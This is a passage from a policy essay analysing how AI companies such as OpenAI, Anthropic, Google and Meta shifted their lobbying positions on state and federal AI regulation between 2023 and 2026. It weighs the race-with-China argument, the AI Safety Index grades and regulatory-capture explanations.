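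OpenAI abruptly changed its position in spring 2026. It had supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from some liability, which disappointed some of its employees. It dropped that bill and endorsed SB 315, which included compulsory audits. Build American AI also endorsed SB 315, and Leading the Future endorsed the RAISE Act despite spending millions against Bores, but both endorsements came too late to affect whether the legislatures passed the bills. Transformer noted that these changes followed OpenAI's, which could mean that the company still influenced the network or that the network did not want to oppose laws it could no longer stop.

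Stan (2026) argues in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* that OpenAI never contradicted itself, because reverse federalism and preemption are two routes to one national standard. In Stan's view, the company supports lawmaking at whichever level lets it influence the text.

This explains OpenAI's published positions well, since a company can support SB 315 as a model for federal law and also want the federal law to replace it.

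The desire for a national standard explains the election spending less well. Such a standard could be as demanding as OpenAI's blueprint, or it could require almost nothing, and candidates who oppose strict regulation are more likely to vote for a weak one. Andreessen Horowitz's aims also differ from OpenAI's. Another group the firm backs, the American Innovators Network, opposed both SB 315 and the RAISE Act. If Leading the Future succeeds on its largest donors' terms, Congress could preempt the state laws OpenAI now praises without imposing the duties OpenAI says should replace them.

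The network had announced at its launch that it would oppose politicians it saw as obstacles, so a campaign against the sponsor of a state AI law was a foreseeable use of Brockman's money. He could reasonably answer that a donor does not control a super PAC, and he said in a May interview that he did not agree with all of its spending decisions. Lehane also criticised its tactics. Brockman told staff that he would give no more, but the committee already had his $25 million.

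## Studies of company language and the argument from the race with China

Companies that wanted federal preemption in 2025 often argued that state laws would help China overtake the United States. Three academic studies of how companies and executives talk about AI help show whether the companies adopted this argument when they turned against regulation or had been using it all along, although the studies were mainly about other questions.

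### Three studies of company language

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed about 15 hours of testimony from all six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, including those where Altman, Amodei and Smith spoke. Leach grouped short passages into themes and looked for beliefs that industry witnesses promoted and senators took up. The three most prominent were that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies serve the nation's values and interests by building it. Leach calls the last of these "AI nationalism".

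AI nationalism was present from the first hearing, in May 2023, where Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, worried that China was building AI to reinforce the values of its Communist Party and asked how America could promote AI that strengthened open societies. But Leach's category is broad enough to include Altman's remark that new laws should not stop small companies and researchers from innovating, which mentions no other country. Leach doesn't count how often each theme occurs, so the study can't show whether AI nationalism became more common. Leach also doesn't discuss the licensing that Altman and Smith proposed at these hearings, although their proposals are hard to reconcile with the conclusion that industry witnesses wanted permissive rules.

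*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) covered a longer period and used only written texts. From a list of 19 powerful executives and investors, Pérez-Urbina picked the seven who had written most substantially about AI and society, and took two texts by each, published between 2017 and 2025. Of the seven, Altman, Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai and Microsoft AI's Mustafa Suleyman run AI businesses. The other three, including Marc Andreessen, are investors.

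Pérez-Urbina labelled sentences that expressed or challenged an excessive trust in technology as the answer to social problems. The labels count per 1,000 words of text, and the most important ones count double. If P is the total in favour of this doctrine and A the total against it, each text gets two scores:

adherence = P − A

balance = min(P, A) / (P + A)

Suppose a 2,000-word essay has ten sentences predicting a technological utopia, which count double, and five admitting a risk, which count once. Then P is 10 and A is 2.5, so its adherence is 7.5 and its balance is 0.2. Balance runs from 0 for a completely one-sided text to 0.5 for an evenly balanced one.

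Adherence rose between the two texts for five of the seven authors. Pichai was slightly critical in a 2020 article on why Google thought AI needed regulation, but strongly enthusiastic in 2025. The most extreme scores in both directions came after the release of ChatGPT. Amodei's 2023 remarks on Anthropic's safety policy were among the most critical texts, and a 2024 essay by Altman was among the most enthusiastic.

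Two texts per person are too few to establish a trend, and Pérez-Urbina warns that a change of audience or occasion could explain the differences. The scores also measure faith in technology, not opposition to regulation or fear of China. An author who recommended export controls in response to a worry about China would presumably score as a critic of the doctrine, because export controls are not a technological fix. Pérez-Urbina suggests that competition with China contributed to the change in tone, but bases this on the history of the period rather than on the scores.

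Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) studied only OpenAI in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*. They collected 424 articles from its website and 30 research publications, dating from December 2015 to July 2025, and counted words related to 75 concepts. They also read the texts that mentioned ethics and used software to group phrases with similar meanings. Only 16 of the 424 articles contained "ethics" or a related word. Mentions of safety on the website rose from 64 in 2022 to 687 in 2024, and mentions of risk from 45 to 386.

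The researchers argue that OpenAI replaced the language of ethics with that of safety, sidelining questions of justice and the people AI affects. They call this ethics-washing, which means using ethical language to improve a company's reputation rather than to constrain what it does. Their evidence supports the change in vocabulary better than the claim about motive, because they did not compare OpenAI's words with its technical practice. Their keyword counts are also raw annual totals, which partly reflect how much OpenAI published. The keywords they report by year do not include China or competition.

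OpenAI continued to discuss safety on its website in 2025 but said little about it in its March 2025 submission to the White House. In the study, mentions of safety on the website averaged about 57 a month in 2024 and 46 a month in the first seven months of 2025. The submission's main theme was China, and it used the word "safety" only three times.

### When the race entered the argument

Technology companies were warning about China well before the dispute over AI licensing. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing, which included a warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. In June 2023, five weeks after Altman's first hearing, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer said that the Chinese Communist Party could leap ahead and set the rules for AI. The same year, a technology trade group told senators that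 excessive regulation would give authoritarian countries an advantage.

Andreessen used the argument against AI safety regulation in 2023 too. In an essay quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, he wrote that the greatest risk of AI was that China would achieve global dominance and the West would not. Two years later, his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, was one of the main backers of Leading the Future.

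The language of national competition had already been used against regulation when OpenAI and Microsoft asked for licensing. Altman and Smith did not use it against licensing at the time, but OpenAI did use it in its August 2024 letter against SB 1047. When DeepSeek released R1 five months later, it gave OpenAI a better example for an argument the company had already adopted.

An article in Transformer describes Silicon Valley's largest companies as promoting the idea of a race with China in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. The article draws on research by its author with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, including Transformer's editor. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion, from other work, that American actors almost entirely created the story of a race with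 China to superintelligence. The companies' interest in this story is a reason to check it, but does not make it false.

### The steps of the argument

The race argument against regulation has four premises:

1. Regulation slows American developers.
2. The American lead is small enough for the delay to matter.
3. China's developers will not face a similar delay.
4. Losing the lead would do more harm than the regulation prevents.

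If all four are true, they count against federal regulation as much as state regulation, so Congress would have as much reason to reject OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint as to override SB 53.

A company that wants to displace state laws in particular therefore also needs the patchwork argument that many different state laws delay developers more than one equally strict national law would. This argument does not involve China, and it does not establish how strict the national law should be, since a national licensing regime would end the patchwork just as well as a light disclosure rule. Together, the two arguments support a law that is both national and light, which is what Altman requested in 2025.

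The ten-year moratorium is harder to defend with the patchwork argument alone because it came with no national standard. Its supporters also needed to show that having no frontier safety rules was better than having state ones.

### What a patchwork costs

Companies claimed that a patchwork of state laws would be a burden more often than they measured that burden. In a passage that Abiri quotes, OpenAI told the White House that the patchwork of proposed rules "risks bogging down innovation", but the figure it emphasised was the number of state bills. The number of bills is a poor measure of the burden, since only three states had enacted frontier AI laws by October 2026.

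The cost also depends on how the laws differ. A company can meet both California's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents and New York's 72-hour one by reporting to both states within 72 hours, so it has to report sooner and file a second form. But if two states require different tests for the same danger, the company has to run both. If their requirements conflict, it cannot sell the same product in both states.

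The three frontier laws are mostly of the first kind, and OpenAI has praised them as the basis for a common approach. The companies could reply that laws that match today may diverge once fifty legislatures have amended them. That concern is reasonable and a good argument for a federal standard, but it is a weaker argument for haste, since Congress could wait to see whether the laws do diverge.

### Does regulation slow developers?

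Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that every month gained by moving faster is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk that oversight could bring. He argues that it rests on false assumptions about how long a lead lasts, how much regulation costs, and whether reaching the frontier first makes a country safer.

Abiri's evidence on cost comes mostly from other industries. Britain's financial regulator cut the time to authorisation by 40% with a "sandbox" in which firms could test new products under supervision. After reforms to the US drug approval system, the median review time fell from 26.6 months to 9.9. A review of 58 studies found that environmental regulation tends to encourage innovation. Abiri also follows the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who attributes Europe's weakness in technology more to its capital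 markets, bankruptcy rules, immigration policy and labour laws than to digital regulation.

These examples show that regulators can work quickly or slowly, but not that AI developers would move as fast with regulation as without it. The sandbox saved time only in comparison with Britain's ordinary approval process. A review that took 9.9 months, as the drug review did, would still be long in an industry that releases new frontier models every few months. Abiri accepts that bad rules are expensive, and cites an estimate that the Dodd-Frank financial reforms raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year.

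In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter and admitted that its own new safeguards had delayed its research. This admission is better evidence for the first premise, which therefore seems true of serious safety measures. But a company can accept that premise and still want the law.

### A lead of months

In January 2024 the best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3% on Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' preferences. By February 2025 the lead was 1.7%, according to the Stanford figures that Abiri uses. The gap on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in about a year. The MMLU result exaggerates how much China caught up, because scores bunch together when the best models approach the top of a test. But the gap narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power and attracted $109 billion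 in private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion.

A lead measured in time is easier to compare with the delay a law would cause. Modern Diplomacy's *AI Sovereignty and the New Cold War* cites estimates from April 2026 that DeepSeek's V4 model was about three to six months behind OpenAI's best. It doesn't explain the method behind them, so they are only a rough guide. The table compares that lead with the waiting time under several kinds of rule, counting a month as 30 days.

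| Rule | Waiting time | Share of a three-to-six-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| State disclosure laws | None required | 0% |
| Voluntary federal testing under Trump's June 2026 order | Up to 30 days | Up to 17–33% |
| Amodei's proposed wait before a new model helps build the next | 60–90 days | 33–100% |
| Review as long as the FDA's for a new drug | 6–10 months | All of it |

The second premise is therefore a serious objection to a slow licensing system but a weak one to the state laws that companies wanted to override. Complying with those laws takes staff time, but companies don't have to wait for official approval before releasing a finished model.

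A wait before further development can also cause longer delays than a wait before release. If a company must hold each finished model for 30 days but can keep working on its successor, the public gets every model 30 days late, and the delay does not grow. Amodei's proposed wait applies to using one model to build the next, so some of the delay could carry over to each new generation. Over three generations, a 60-day wait could add up to a delay of as much as 180 days, though less if the developer used the time well.

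#### Could a small lead become permanent?

The size of America's lead is a problem for the race argument. If China can catch up in a few months, keeping the lead may not be worth much, since America will probably lose it anyway. Abiri argues that a country that gives up safety rules to gain a few months accepts lasting risks for a temporary benefit.

The companies have a serious reply, which is that AI may soon do most of the research needed to improve AI, and a small lead could then become permanent. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "dominance doctrine". On this view, the leader's AI systems make faster progress than its rivals', so the gap keeps growing until the leader can overpower everyone else. The paper quotes an essay by Amodei which suggested that a temporary lead could become "a durable advantage".

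A fixed lead in time matters more when AI progresses faster. Suppose one could measure the ability of AI systems on a numerical scale, and one country stayed four months ahead of its rival. If ability doubled every eight months, its systems would be about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. If automated research made ability double every month, they would be 16 times as capable. The leader could gain a decisive military advantage while staying only four months ahead.

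There was little sign of such a break by spring 2026. In an old pitch to investors, which Amadori and colleagues also quote, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. The April estimate of DeepSeek's position does not fit that prediction. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian research institute oiip, describes a steady pattern in which open-source models close the gap to the leading ones within months. It adds that whether the pattern continues depends on the contest between firms protecting their best models and rivals trying to reproduce them more cheaply.

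If Chinese developers advance partly by reproducing American models, slowing frontier development in the United States would slow them too, and the American lead would shrink by less than the length of the delay. Regulation would therefore hurt the United States less in the race than the companies suggest, but only while China is still behind.

A lead could also matter without becoming permanent, which is a more modest argument than the dominance doctrine. If the race is for worldwide adoption, as Smith argued in 2025, a lead of a few months could matter because customers who have built their business on one company's models may be slow to switch.

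### China's own rules

China regulates AI too, and in one respect more strictly than any American state. Since August 2023, its Interim Measures have required companies to register their algorithms and pass security assessments before offering some generative AI services to the public. Abiri reports that Baidu, one of China's largest technology companies, had to hold back its ERNIE chatbot for about six months during its assessment. This was a form of pre-release approval, which Altman called disastrous when Cruz asked him about it in 2025.

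At one of the hearings that Leach studied, Rijul Gupta, chief executive of the start-up Deep Media, warned senators against copying China's regulations. He used China as an example of too much regulation, although in the race argument it is a country that will regulate too little.

The companies can still defend a narrower version of the third premise. China dropped a blanket licensing requirement from its draft before the rules took effect, and Reuters judged the final version "far less onerous". The process also became faster. Eleven companies had approval by early September 2023, less than a month after the rules began, and 346 services had registered by March 2025. Abiri himself cites the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, who thinks lenient enforcement may give Chinese firms a short-term advantage over American and European ones.

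The Chinese rules also have a different purpose. They apply to services for the public and require companies to uphold "core socialist values", so they can delay a chatbot without slowing a laboratory that is training a model for research or military use. An American rule on training frontier models could affect the race more. Chinese developers do face regulation, but they may face less of the kind that slows frontier work.

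### What losing the lead would cost

The fourth premise compares two harms, and which is greater depends on what each side expects AI to do. If one country could use AI to dominate the world, it would matter greatly which country built it first. But AI that powerful would also do enormous damage if its developers lost control of it. Amadori and colleagues point out that the dominance doctrine assumes the winner will be able to control what it builds. A company that uses the doctrine to oppose regulation has to explain why that assumption is safe.

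Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly but both would do better by cooperating. Each country's payoff depends on what both do:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | US 3, China 3 | US 0, China 4 |
| US races | US 4, China 0 | US 2, China 2 |

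The United States gets more by racing whatever China does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if China holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if China races. China faces the same choice, so both race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that this table leaves out the dangers of racing, which include misaligned AI, misuse and preventive war. They use the numbers only to rank the outcomes, but treating them as amounts shows how these dangers could change the best choice. If the extra danger lowers a country's score for racing by 1.5 points, the United States gets 2.5 by racing while China holds back, less than the 3 it would get by holding back too. If China races, the United States still does better by racing, with 0.5 instead of 0. The right policy then depends on what China is doing. If the reduction is more than 2 points, racing is a mistake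 even when China races.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race, and Chinese leaders do not talk publicly as if they were trying to reach superintelligence first. The United States has not consistently behaved as if it were in such a race either, since it has agreed to let Nvidia sell its advanced H200 chips to China under certain conditions. But Rendall and colleagues warn that China may start racing if it comes to believe that the United States already is. Public behaviour is also imperfect evidence, because a country with a secret programme would have good reason to appear not to be racing.

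People who think the race is real can still favour regulation. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who urged America to compete fiercely with China, argued in 2024 that a healthy lead would let the country give up part of it to work on safety.

The companies could fairly object that Abiri attacks a more extreme position than theirs. None of them has to believe that being a month faster outweighs any possible reduction in risk. OpenAI and Google offered voluntary testing in 2025 even as they asked for preemption, and a company can oppose a particular bill because it thinks the bill does too little good to justify the burden it imposes. But a company making that argument has to discuss the bill's duties, and OpenAI's letter on SB 1047 did not.

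### Export controls and state laws

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain that the belief that a country should race leads to two separate policies. The country should avoid slowing its own developers, and it should try to slow its rivals. A company can support either policy without the other.

Anthropic has mostly supported slowing rivals. It asked the Trump administration for tighter limits on chip exports because of China, and later endorsed SB 53 in California and SB 315 in Illinois, which both impose obligations on American developers, including Anthropic. These positions are compatible because, if export controls delay China by three months, the United States can adopt safety rules that delay its own developers by up to three months and still keep its lead. Abiri groups Anthropic with OpenAI and Google as companies that used national security language to seek relief from regulation,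 although Anthropic's submission did not ask for preemption of state law.

In 2025, Meta cited competition with China to argue against export controls on open models. Zuckerberg moved closer to the full racing view in August 2026, when he wrote of the need for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals" (quoted in Rendall et al.).

Altman and Amodei have both said that democracies need to develop the most powerful AI before authoritarian states do. Yet in 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53 within a month of OpenAI asking for a way to avoid California's requirements.

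## Which firms changed most, and whether safety branding predicted it

The race argument alone can't explain why OpenAI and Anthropic treated SB 53 differently. Safety branding might explain the difference better. Testing this requires placing the firms' positions on a common scale and deciding what counts as keeping a position.

### Six firms on one ladder

The table shows the strictest obligation on frontier developers that each firm or its leader publicly supported in the United States each year. Voluntary commitments score 1, mandatory disclosure 2, mandatory testing or audit 3, and licensing or other pre-release approval 4. A range means the firm's statements can be read in more than one way, and a dash means its position is unclear or unknown.

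| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | State law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | Opposed SB 1047; sought preemption in 2025; in 2026 backed matching state laws until Congress replaces them |
| Microsoft | 4 | – | 1–3 | – | Neutral on SB 1047; reportedly lobbied for the 2025 moratorium |
| Anthropic | 3–4 | 2–3 | 2–3 | 3–4 | Sought a weaker SB 1047, then mildly favoured it; opposed the moratorium; endorsed SB 53 and SB 315; drafted a bill that would override some state laws |
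| Google | 1 | 1 | 1 | – | Opposed SB 1047; sought preemption in 2025 |
| Meta | 1 | 1 | 1 | – | Opposed SB 1047; reportedly lobbied for the 2025 moratorium |
| xAI | – | 3 | – | – | Musk backed SB 1047; no known position since |

Several of these scores are judgement calls. In 2023 Amodei wanted models to pass safety tests before release, which scores 4 if the government judges the result and 3 if it doesn't. In 2024 Anthropic itself proposed disclosure, but Amodei also thought that the benefits of SB 1047, which included audits, probably outweighed its drawbacks. Anthropic's 2025 framework scores 2, although the company told the White House that testing should be compulsory if there was evidence of critical risk. For 2026, Amodei's June essay scores 4 and the weaker bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress scores 3.

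Microsoft's 2025 score has a wide range because Smith recommended pre-release reviews without saying whether they should be mandatory. xAI's only score is based on one post by Musk. Google and Meta score 1 in 2023 because they signed the White House commitments and didn't ask for anything stricter for model developers.

The numbers only rank the instruments. For a company, the step from an audit to a licence may be much bigger than the step from disclosure to an audit, so adding up the steps gives only a rough total.

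### How far a firm moved and where it ended

OpenAI moved the most, falling three rungs between 2023 and 2024 and climbing two by 2026, for a total of five. Comparing only the first and last years would show a drop of just one rung. Microsoft fell between one and three rungs by 2025, so its fall may have been as large as OpenAI's, and it is unclear whether it has risen since. Anthropic fell two rungs at most and finished roughly where it started.

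Google and Meta did not change their positions between 2023 and 2025. By this measure they were the most consistent of the six firms, but they had never proposed licensing, so they had no such proposal to abandon. Consistency also doesn't show support for regulation, since a firm can consistently oppose it. In 2026 OpenAI, the least consistent firm, supported heavier duties than Google or Meta had at any point in the previous three years.

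How far a company's position has moved matters to someone deciding whether to believe its next promise. A legislator looking for support for a particular bill cares more about how much the company supports regulation, since a company with inconsistent support is still more help than one that reliably opposes it.

How much a firm appears to have changed also depends on the starting date. Anthropic seems to have asked for steadily more regulation since its transparency framework of July 2025. But in 2023 it was already asking for tests that a model must pass, and it later asked only for disclosure before returning to tests. OpenAI changed its position in the same way, but asked for even less in between. Both firms were asking for less by the summer of 2024 and for more by June 2026, which suggests that some of the causes were common to both.

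OpenAI's view of state law changed less than its position on regulation overall. It has wanted one national standard since at least August 2024, and in a July 2026 post Lehane still warned that "chaos at the state level" would not help safety. But he now used that argument to support new duties. The post called many provisions of Obernolte and Trahan's draft, which required outside assessments of the largest developers, "thoughtful and worthy of support".

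### The AI Safety Index

The best-known comparison of the firms is the AI Safety Index, which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, publishes about twice a year. The July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026 editions all list what companies did about AI laws, but none covers Microsoft, one of the two firms that had most clearly asked for licensing.

The two later editions used much the same method. Staff at the Future of Life Institute collected public documents and sent the companies a survey. Outside experts then graded each company from A to F in six domains, and the institute averaged their grades. The *AI Safety Index* (2025) used eight reviewers, 35 indicators and evidence up to 8 November. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) used seven reviewers, 37 indicators and evidence up to 3 June, the day after OpenAI published its federal blueprint. The 2026 edition therefore missed the leak of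 Anthropic's draft bill and most of OpenAI's change of position that year.

Policy engagement is one of ten indicators in the information-sharing domain and has no separate grade. Another indicator is whether a company publishes the standing instructions it gives its models. If a reviewer weighted that domain's indicators equally, policy would count for a tenth of the domain grade and a sixtieth of the overall grade. But the institute let reviewers choose their own weights and kept individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much policy counted.

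The table shows the main policy evidence for each firm, with the domain grade from the last two editions.

| Firm | Evidence in July 2025 | Added in December 2025 | Added in July 2026 | Grade, December 2025 to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Cautious support for SB 1047; opposed preemption | Endorsed SB 53 | Endorsed SB 315; gave $20 million to a group favouring regulation | A− to B+ |
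| OpenAI | Lobbied on the EU AI Act; opposed SB 1047; supported preemption | Letter asking Newsom to align with federal and global rules | Endorsed SB 315; Brockman's super PAC | B to B− |
| Google DeepMind | Lobbied on the EU AI Act; opposed SB 1047; supported preemption | Trade group opposed SB 53 | Trade group opposed SB 315 | C to B− |
| Meta | Lobbied on the EU AI Act; opposed SB 1047 and, through trade groups, the RAISE Act; supported preemption | No public stance on SB 53 | Trade group opposed SB 315 | D− to D+ |
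| xAI | Musk supported SB 1047 | No public stance on SB 53 | No public stance on SB 315 | C to D |

The grades don't depend on policy alone. Google DeepMind's rose even though the only new policy evidence listed for it was a trade group's opposition to the Illinois bill. Anthropic's fell although its new policy evidence was favourable. Two reviewers had also left the panel and one had joined, so the change in graders may explain part of the movement.

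The grades also measure how much a company supports stronger safety standards, not whether its position has changed. The institute gives an A in this domain to a company that "publicly and legislatively advocates for stronger safety and accountability standards" and an F to one that actively undermines safety regulation, so a company that had opposed regulation for ten years would get no credit for consistency.

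#### Reviewers' comments and errors in the evidence

The reviewers' comments are more informative than the grades. In December 2025 the institute advised OpenAI and Google DeepMind to lobby less against state safety rules, and in July 2026 it advised both to align their policy positions with their safety commitments. Reviewers criticised OpenAI for changing course on Illinois legislation within a month and for its connection to Leading the Future. They also saw a gap between the public warnings of Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and the conduct of Google, which one reviewer called "largely uncooperative on policy".

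Some of the underlying evidence is unreliable. The July 2026 edition lists OpenAI as having no public stance on SB 53, but its summary criticizes the company for opposing the bill. It attributes OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 to duties such as outside evaluations and incident reporting, but in its letter OpenAI mainly argued about which level of government should regulate. The entry for Google counts TechNet's opposition to SB 53 against the company. The entries for OpenAI and Anthropic don't mention TechNet, although both companies belonged to it during the fight over SB 1047.

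The institute also campaigns for AI regulation, and it organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the largest models. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* noted that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Two of the ten information-sharing indicators give companies credit for answering the institute's survey or endorsing the statement on superintelligence that it promoted in October 2025.

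One reviewer, Sneha Revanur, has an awkward connection to OpenAI, which had subpoenaed the general counsel of Encode, which she founded and leads as president. The institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest, and not every reviewer graded every domain, so Revanur may not have judged OpenAI's policy work.

These problems affect the grades more than the facts, most of which anyone can check in public documents. A critic of regulation could accept the list of bills that Meta opposed and still give the company an A for opposing them.

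### Did safety branding predict anything?

Safety branding could predict either that a firm will keep its position on regulation or that it will favour more regulation than its rivals. The first prediction is harder to support.

With only six firms, even a perfect match between safety branding and consistency would not be statistically significant by the common standard, which requires a probability below 5% that the result would arise by chance. If branding had no connection with how much a firm changed, every ranking of the six would be equally likely. There are 15 ways to choose two firms from six, so two safety-branded firms would be the two that changed least in 1 case out of 15, or about 7%. If only one firm were safety-branded, it would have changed least in 1 case out of 6, or about 17%.

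Safety branding was far from a perfect predictor of which firms would change least. Under the narrow definition, which includes only Anthropic, the branded firm moved more than Google or Meta, unless one reads its record very generously. Counting OpenAI as well weakens the theory much further, because OpenAI moved the most. The wide definition can also include Google DeepMind and xAI, which leaves only Microsoft and Meta unbranded. Those two should then have moved most, but Meta did not change its position.

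A fairer comparison covers only the three firms that wanted binding duties on frontier developers in 2023: OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic. Anthropic probably retreated least. Microsoft would rank ahead of it only on a generous reading of Microsoft president Brad Smith's 2025 remarks and a harsh reading of Anthropic's record. This is the best evidence that firms with a safety brand changed their positions less, but with only three firms, Anthropic would have a one-in-three chance of ranking first even if branding made no difference.

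Safety branding predicts which rung a firm is on better than it predicts how far the firm moved, but if OpenAI counts as branded, the result depends on the year. In 2025 OpenAI was on the same rung as Google and Meta. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic supported the heaviest duties of any firms whose positions are known. Even assuming that Google and Meta stayed on the bottom rung that year, there are only four firms to compare. They form six possible pairs, so the two branded firms would rank highest by chance one time in six.

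Trying several measures also makes it easier to find a pattern by chance. Someone who tests two branded firms on distance, level in 2025 and level in 2026 has three chances at a 1-in-15 coincidence. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one coincidence would be 1 − (14/15)³, or about 19%. They are not fully independent, so the exact figure is different, but the problem remains.

The Future of Life Institute reached a similar view of the wide group. It found that leaders' reassuring messages differed from commercial conduct and positions on legislation at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, the three firms that the wide definition adds to Anthropic.

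#### Evidence against Anthropic's constancy

Anthropic retreated from compulsory tests, worked to narrow SB 1047, and circulated a weaker bill than Amodei recommended in public. Its relatively high scores can obscure these actions.

Anthropic also weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy, the internal safety framework that had committed it to pause if a model became too dangerous for its safeguards. According to the Future of Life Institute, version 3.0 replaced this with a commitment to consider a pause, depending partly on what competitors do. One reviewer wrote that the retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board". OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened similar pledges, so on this point the firm with the strongest safety branding behaved like the others.

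This is better evidence against Anthropic than its changing advice on bills. A company can reasonably accept a weak law when the legislature won't pass a strong one, but Anthropic could pause without anyone else's agreement. It could answer that pausing alone would achieve little if less careful rivals carried on. That may well be right, but it had rivals when it made the promise. Later in 2026, it did voluntarily adopt a 14-day wait before using new models to build their successors.

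The charge that Anthropic moved away from supporting state action is weaker. In its December 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute described the company as "deviating" from that earlier support because its endorsement of SB 53 said federal rules would be better than a patchwork of state laws. But Anthropic had already preferred a federal law in October 2024, and Amodei's essay against the moratorium accepted that a federal standard could replace state laws.

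Even if Anthropic changed less than its rivals, its safety brand may not be the reason. People who cared more about safety may have been more likely both to join the company and to support regulation, in which case the brand would reflect who worked there. A safety brand also makes it easier to support some laws, such as SB 53, which required a framework that Anthropic already had.

### Rival explanations

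A firm's character does not easily explain OpenAI's changes, because its president, chief executive and charter were the same in 2023, 2025 and 2026. Its two largest changes were opposing SB 1047 in August 2024 and coming to support audits, compulsory testing and mandatory national rules between May and September 2026. Other explanations can be tested against these dates.

| Explanation | Opposition to SB 1047, August 2024 | Turn towards regulation, 2026 |
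|---|---|---|
| Capture through heavy rules that keep rivals out | Poor fit | Partial fit |
| Capture through weak rules | Good fit | Poor fit |
| Change of administration | Poor fit, because it came before the election | Partial fit, because officials had become more interested in testing |
| Commercial growth | Good fit | Unclear |
| Open-weight strategy | Poor fit | Poor fit |
| Concrete bills replacing abstract ones | Good fit | Partial fit |
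| New evidence of danger | Poor fit | Good fit from July, partial fit before |

#### Regulatory capture

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines regulatory capture as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence on policymakers. Lobbying is therefore capture only if it produces such an outcome. Congress's failure to pass a frontier AI law might count, but one would have to show that the companies caused it.

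Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with experts from government, universities and civil society, none of whom worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. The channel of influence mentioned most often was agenda-setting, in 15 interviews. It means shaping which problems and solutions policymakers consider, for example by promoting a company's own safety policy as the model for a law. Direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews, influence through academia in 10, and selective release of information in nine. Donations were described as important in only four, but the interviews took place 18 months before Leading the Future launched.

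Many people who suspect capture have in mind the traditional version, in which established firms ask for heavy regulation because it keeps new competitors out. Fixed compliance costs work this way. A licence that costs $20 million a year takes 0.1% of revenue from a company that earns $20 billion and 10% from one that earns $200 million. *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) warned that the market for the most capable models already tended towards a few large firms, because training is expensive and each extra use is cheap, and that this concentration could lead to more capture.

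This version fits OpenAI's request for licensing in 2023, but it makes the company's opposition to SB 1047 in 2024 hard to explain. OpenAI had grown larger by then and could have met the bill's requirements more easily than a newcomer, so it should have liked the bill. The version also fits 2026 only in part, since OpenAI wanted the rules to cover a handful of rich laboratories and exempt start-ups, though such rules might still burden a company about to join the leaders. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees thought the idea of barriers to entry "just simply doesn't apply" when a single training run costs a billion dollars.

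Most interviewees were more worried about the opposite outcome, in which industry influence leads to weak regulation or none. This version fits OpenAI's behavior in 2024 and 2025 very well, but not its support for audits and penalties in 2026. Together, the two versions can explain every position the company took, as self-interest in strong rules one year and in weak rules the next. An explanation that flexible can't predict what the company will do next, so it needs separate evidence about motives.

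In the interviews, experts gave different reasons why a company might support regulation, including sincere concern, political advantage over a rival, and a wish to turn its existing practices into law so that competitors have to match them. Wei and colleagues also note that many firms that supported regulation in public were much less supportive in private. Anthropic's leaked bill is a later example, from the firm with the strongest safety brand.

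*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 comments on 40 federal requests and proposals about AI to test whether companies overwhelm regulators with technical evidence. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society supplied more research and legal sources. The paper found little support for the idea that public comments alone let companies capture regulators. This fits the consultations of 2023 and 2025, where the companies' letters were mainly useful as statements of what they wanted, but the finding does not cover private meetings.

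For *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues searched news coverage of large international AI events for signs of corporate influence. They identified 27 established patterns, which the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* compares with the methods of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. The catalogue shows that these methods are in use, but not why one company asked for licensing in 2023 and opposed a weaker bill in 2024.

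#### The change of administration

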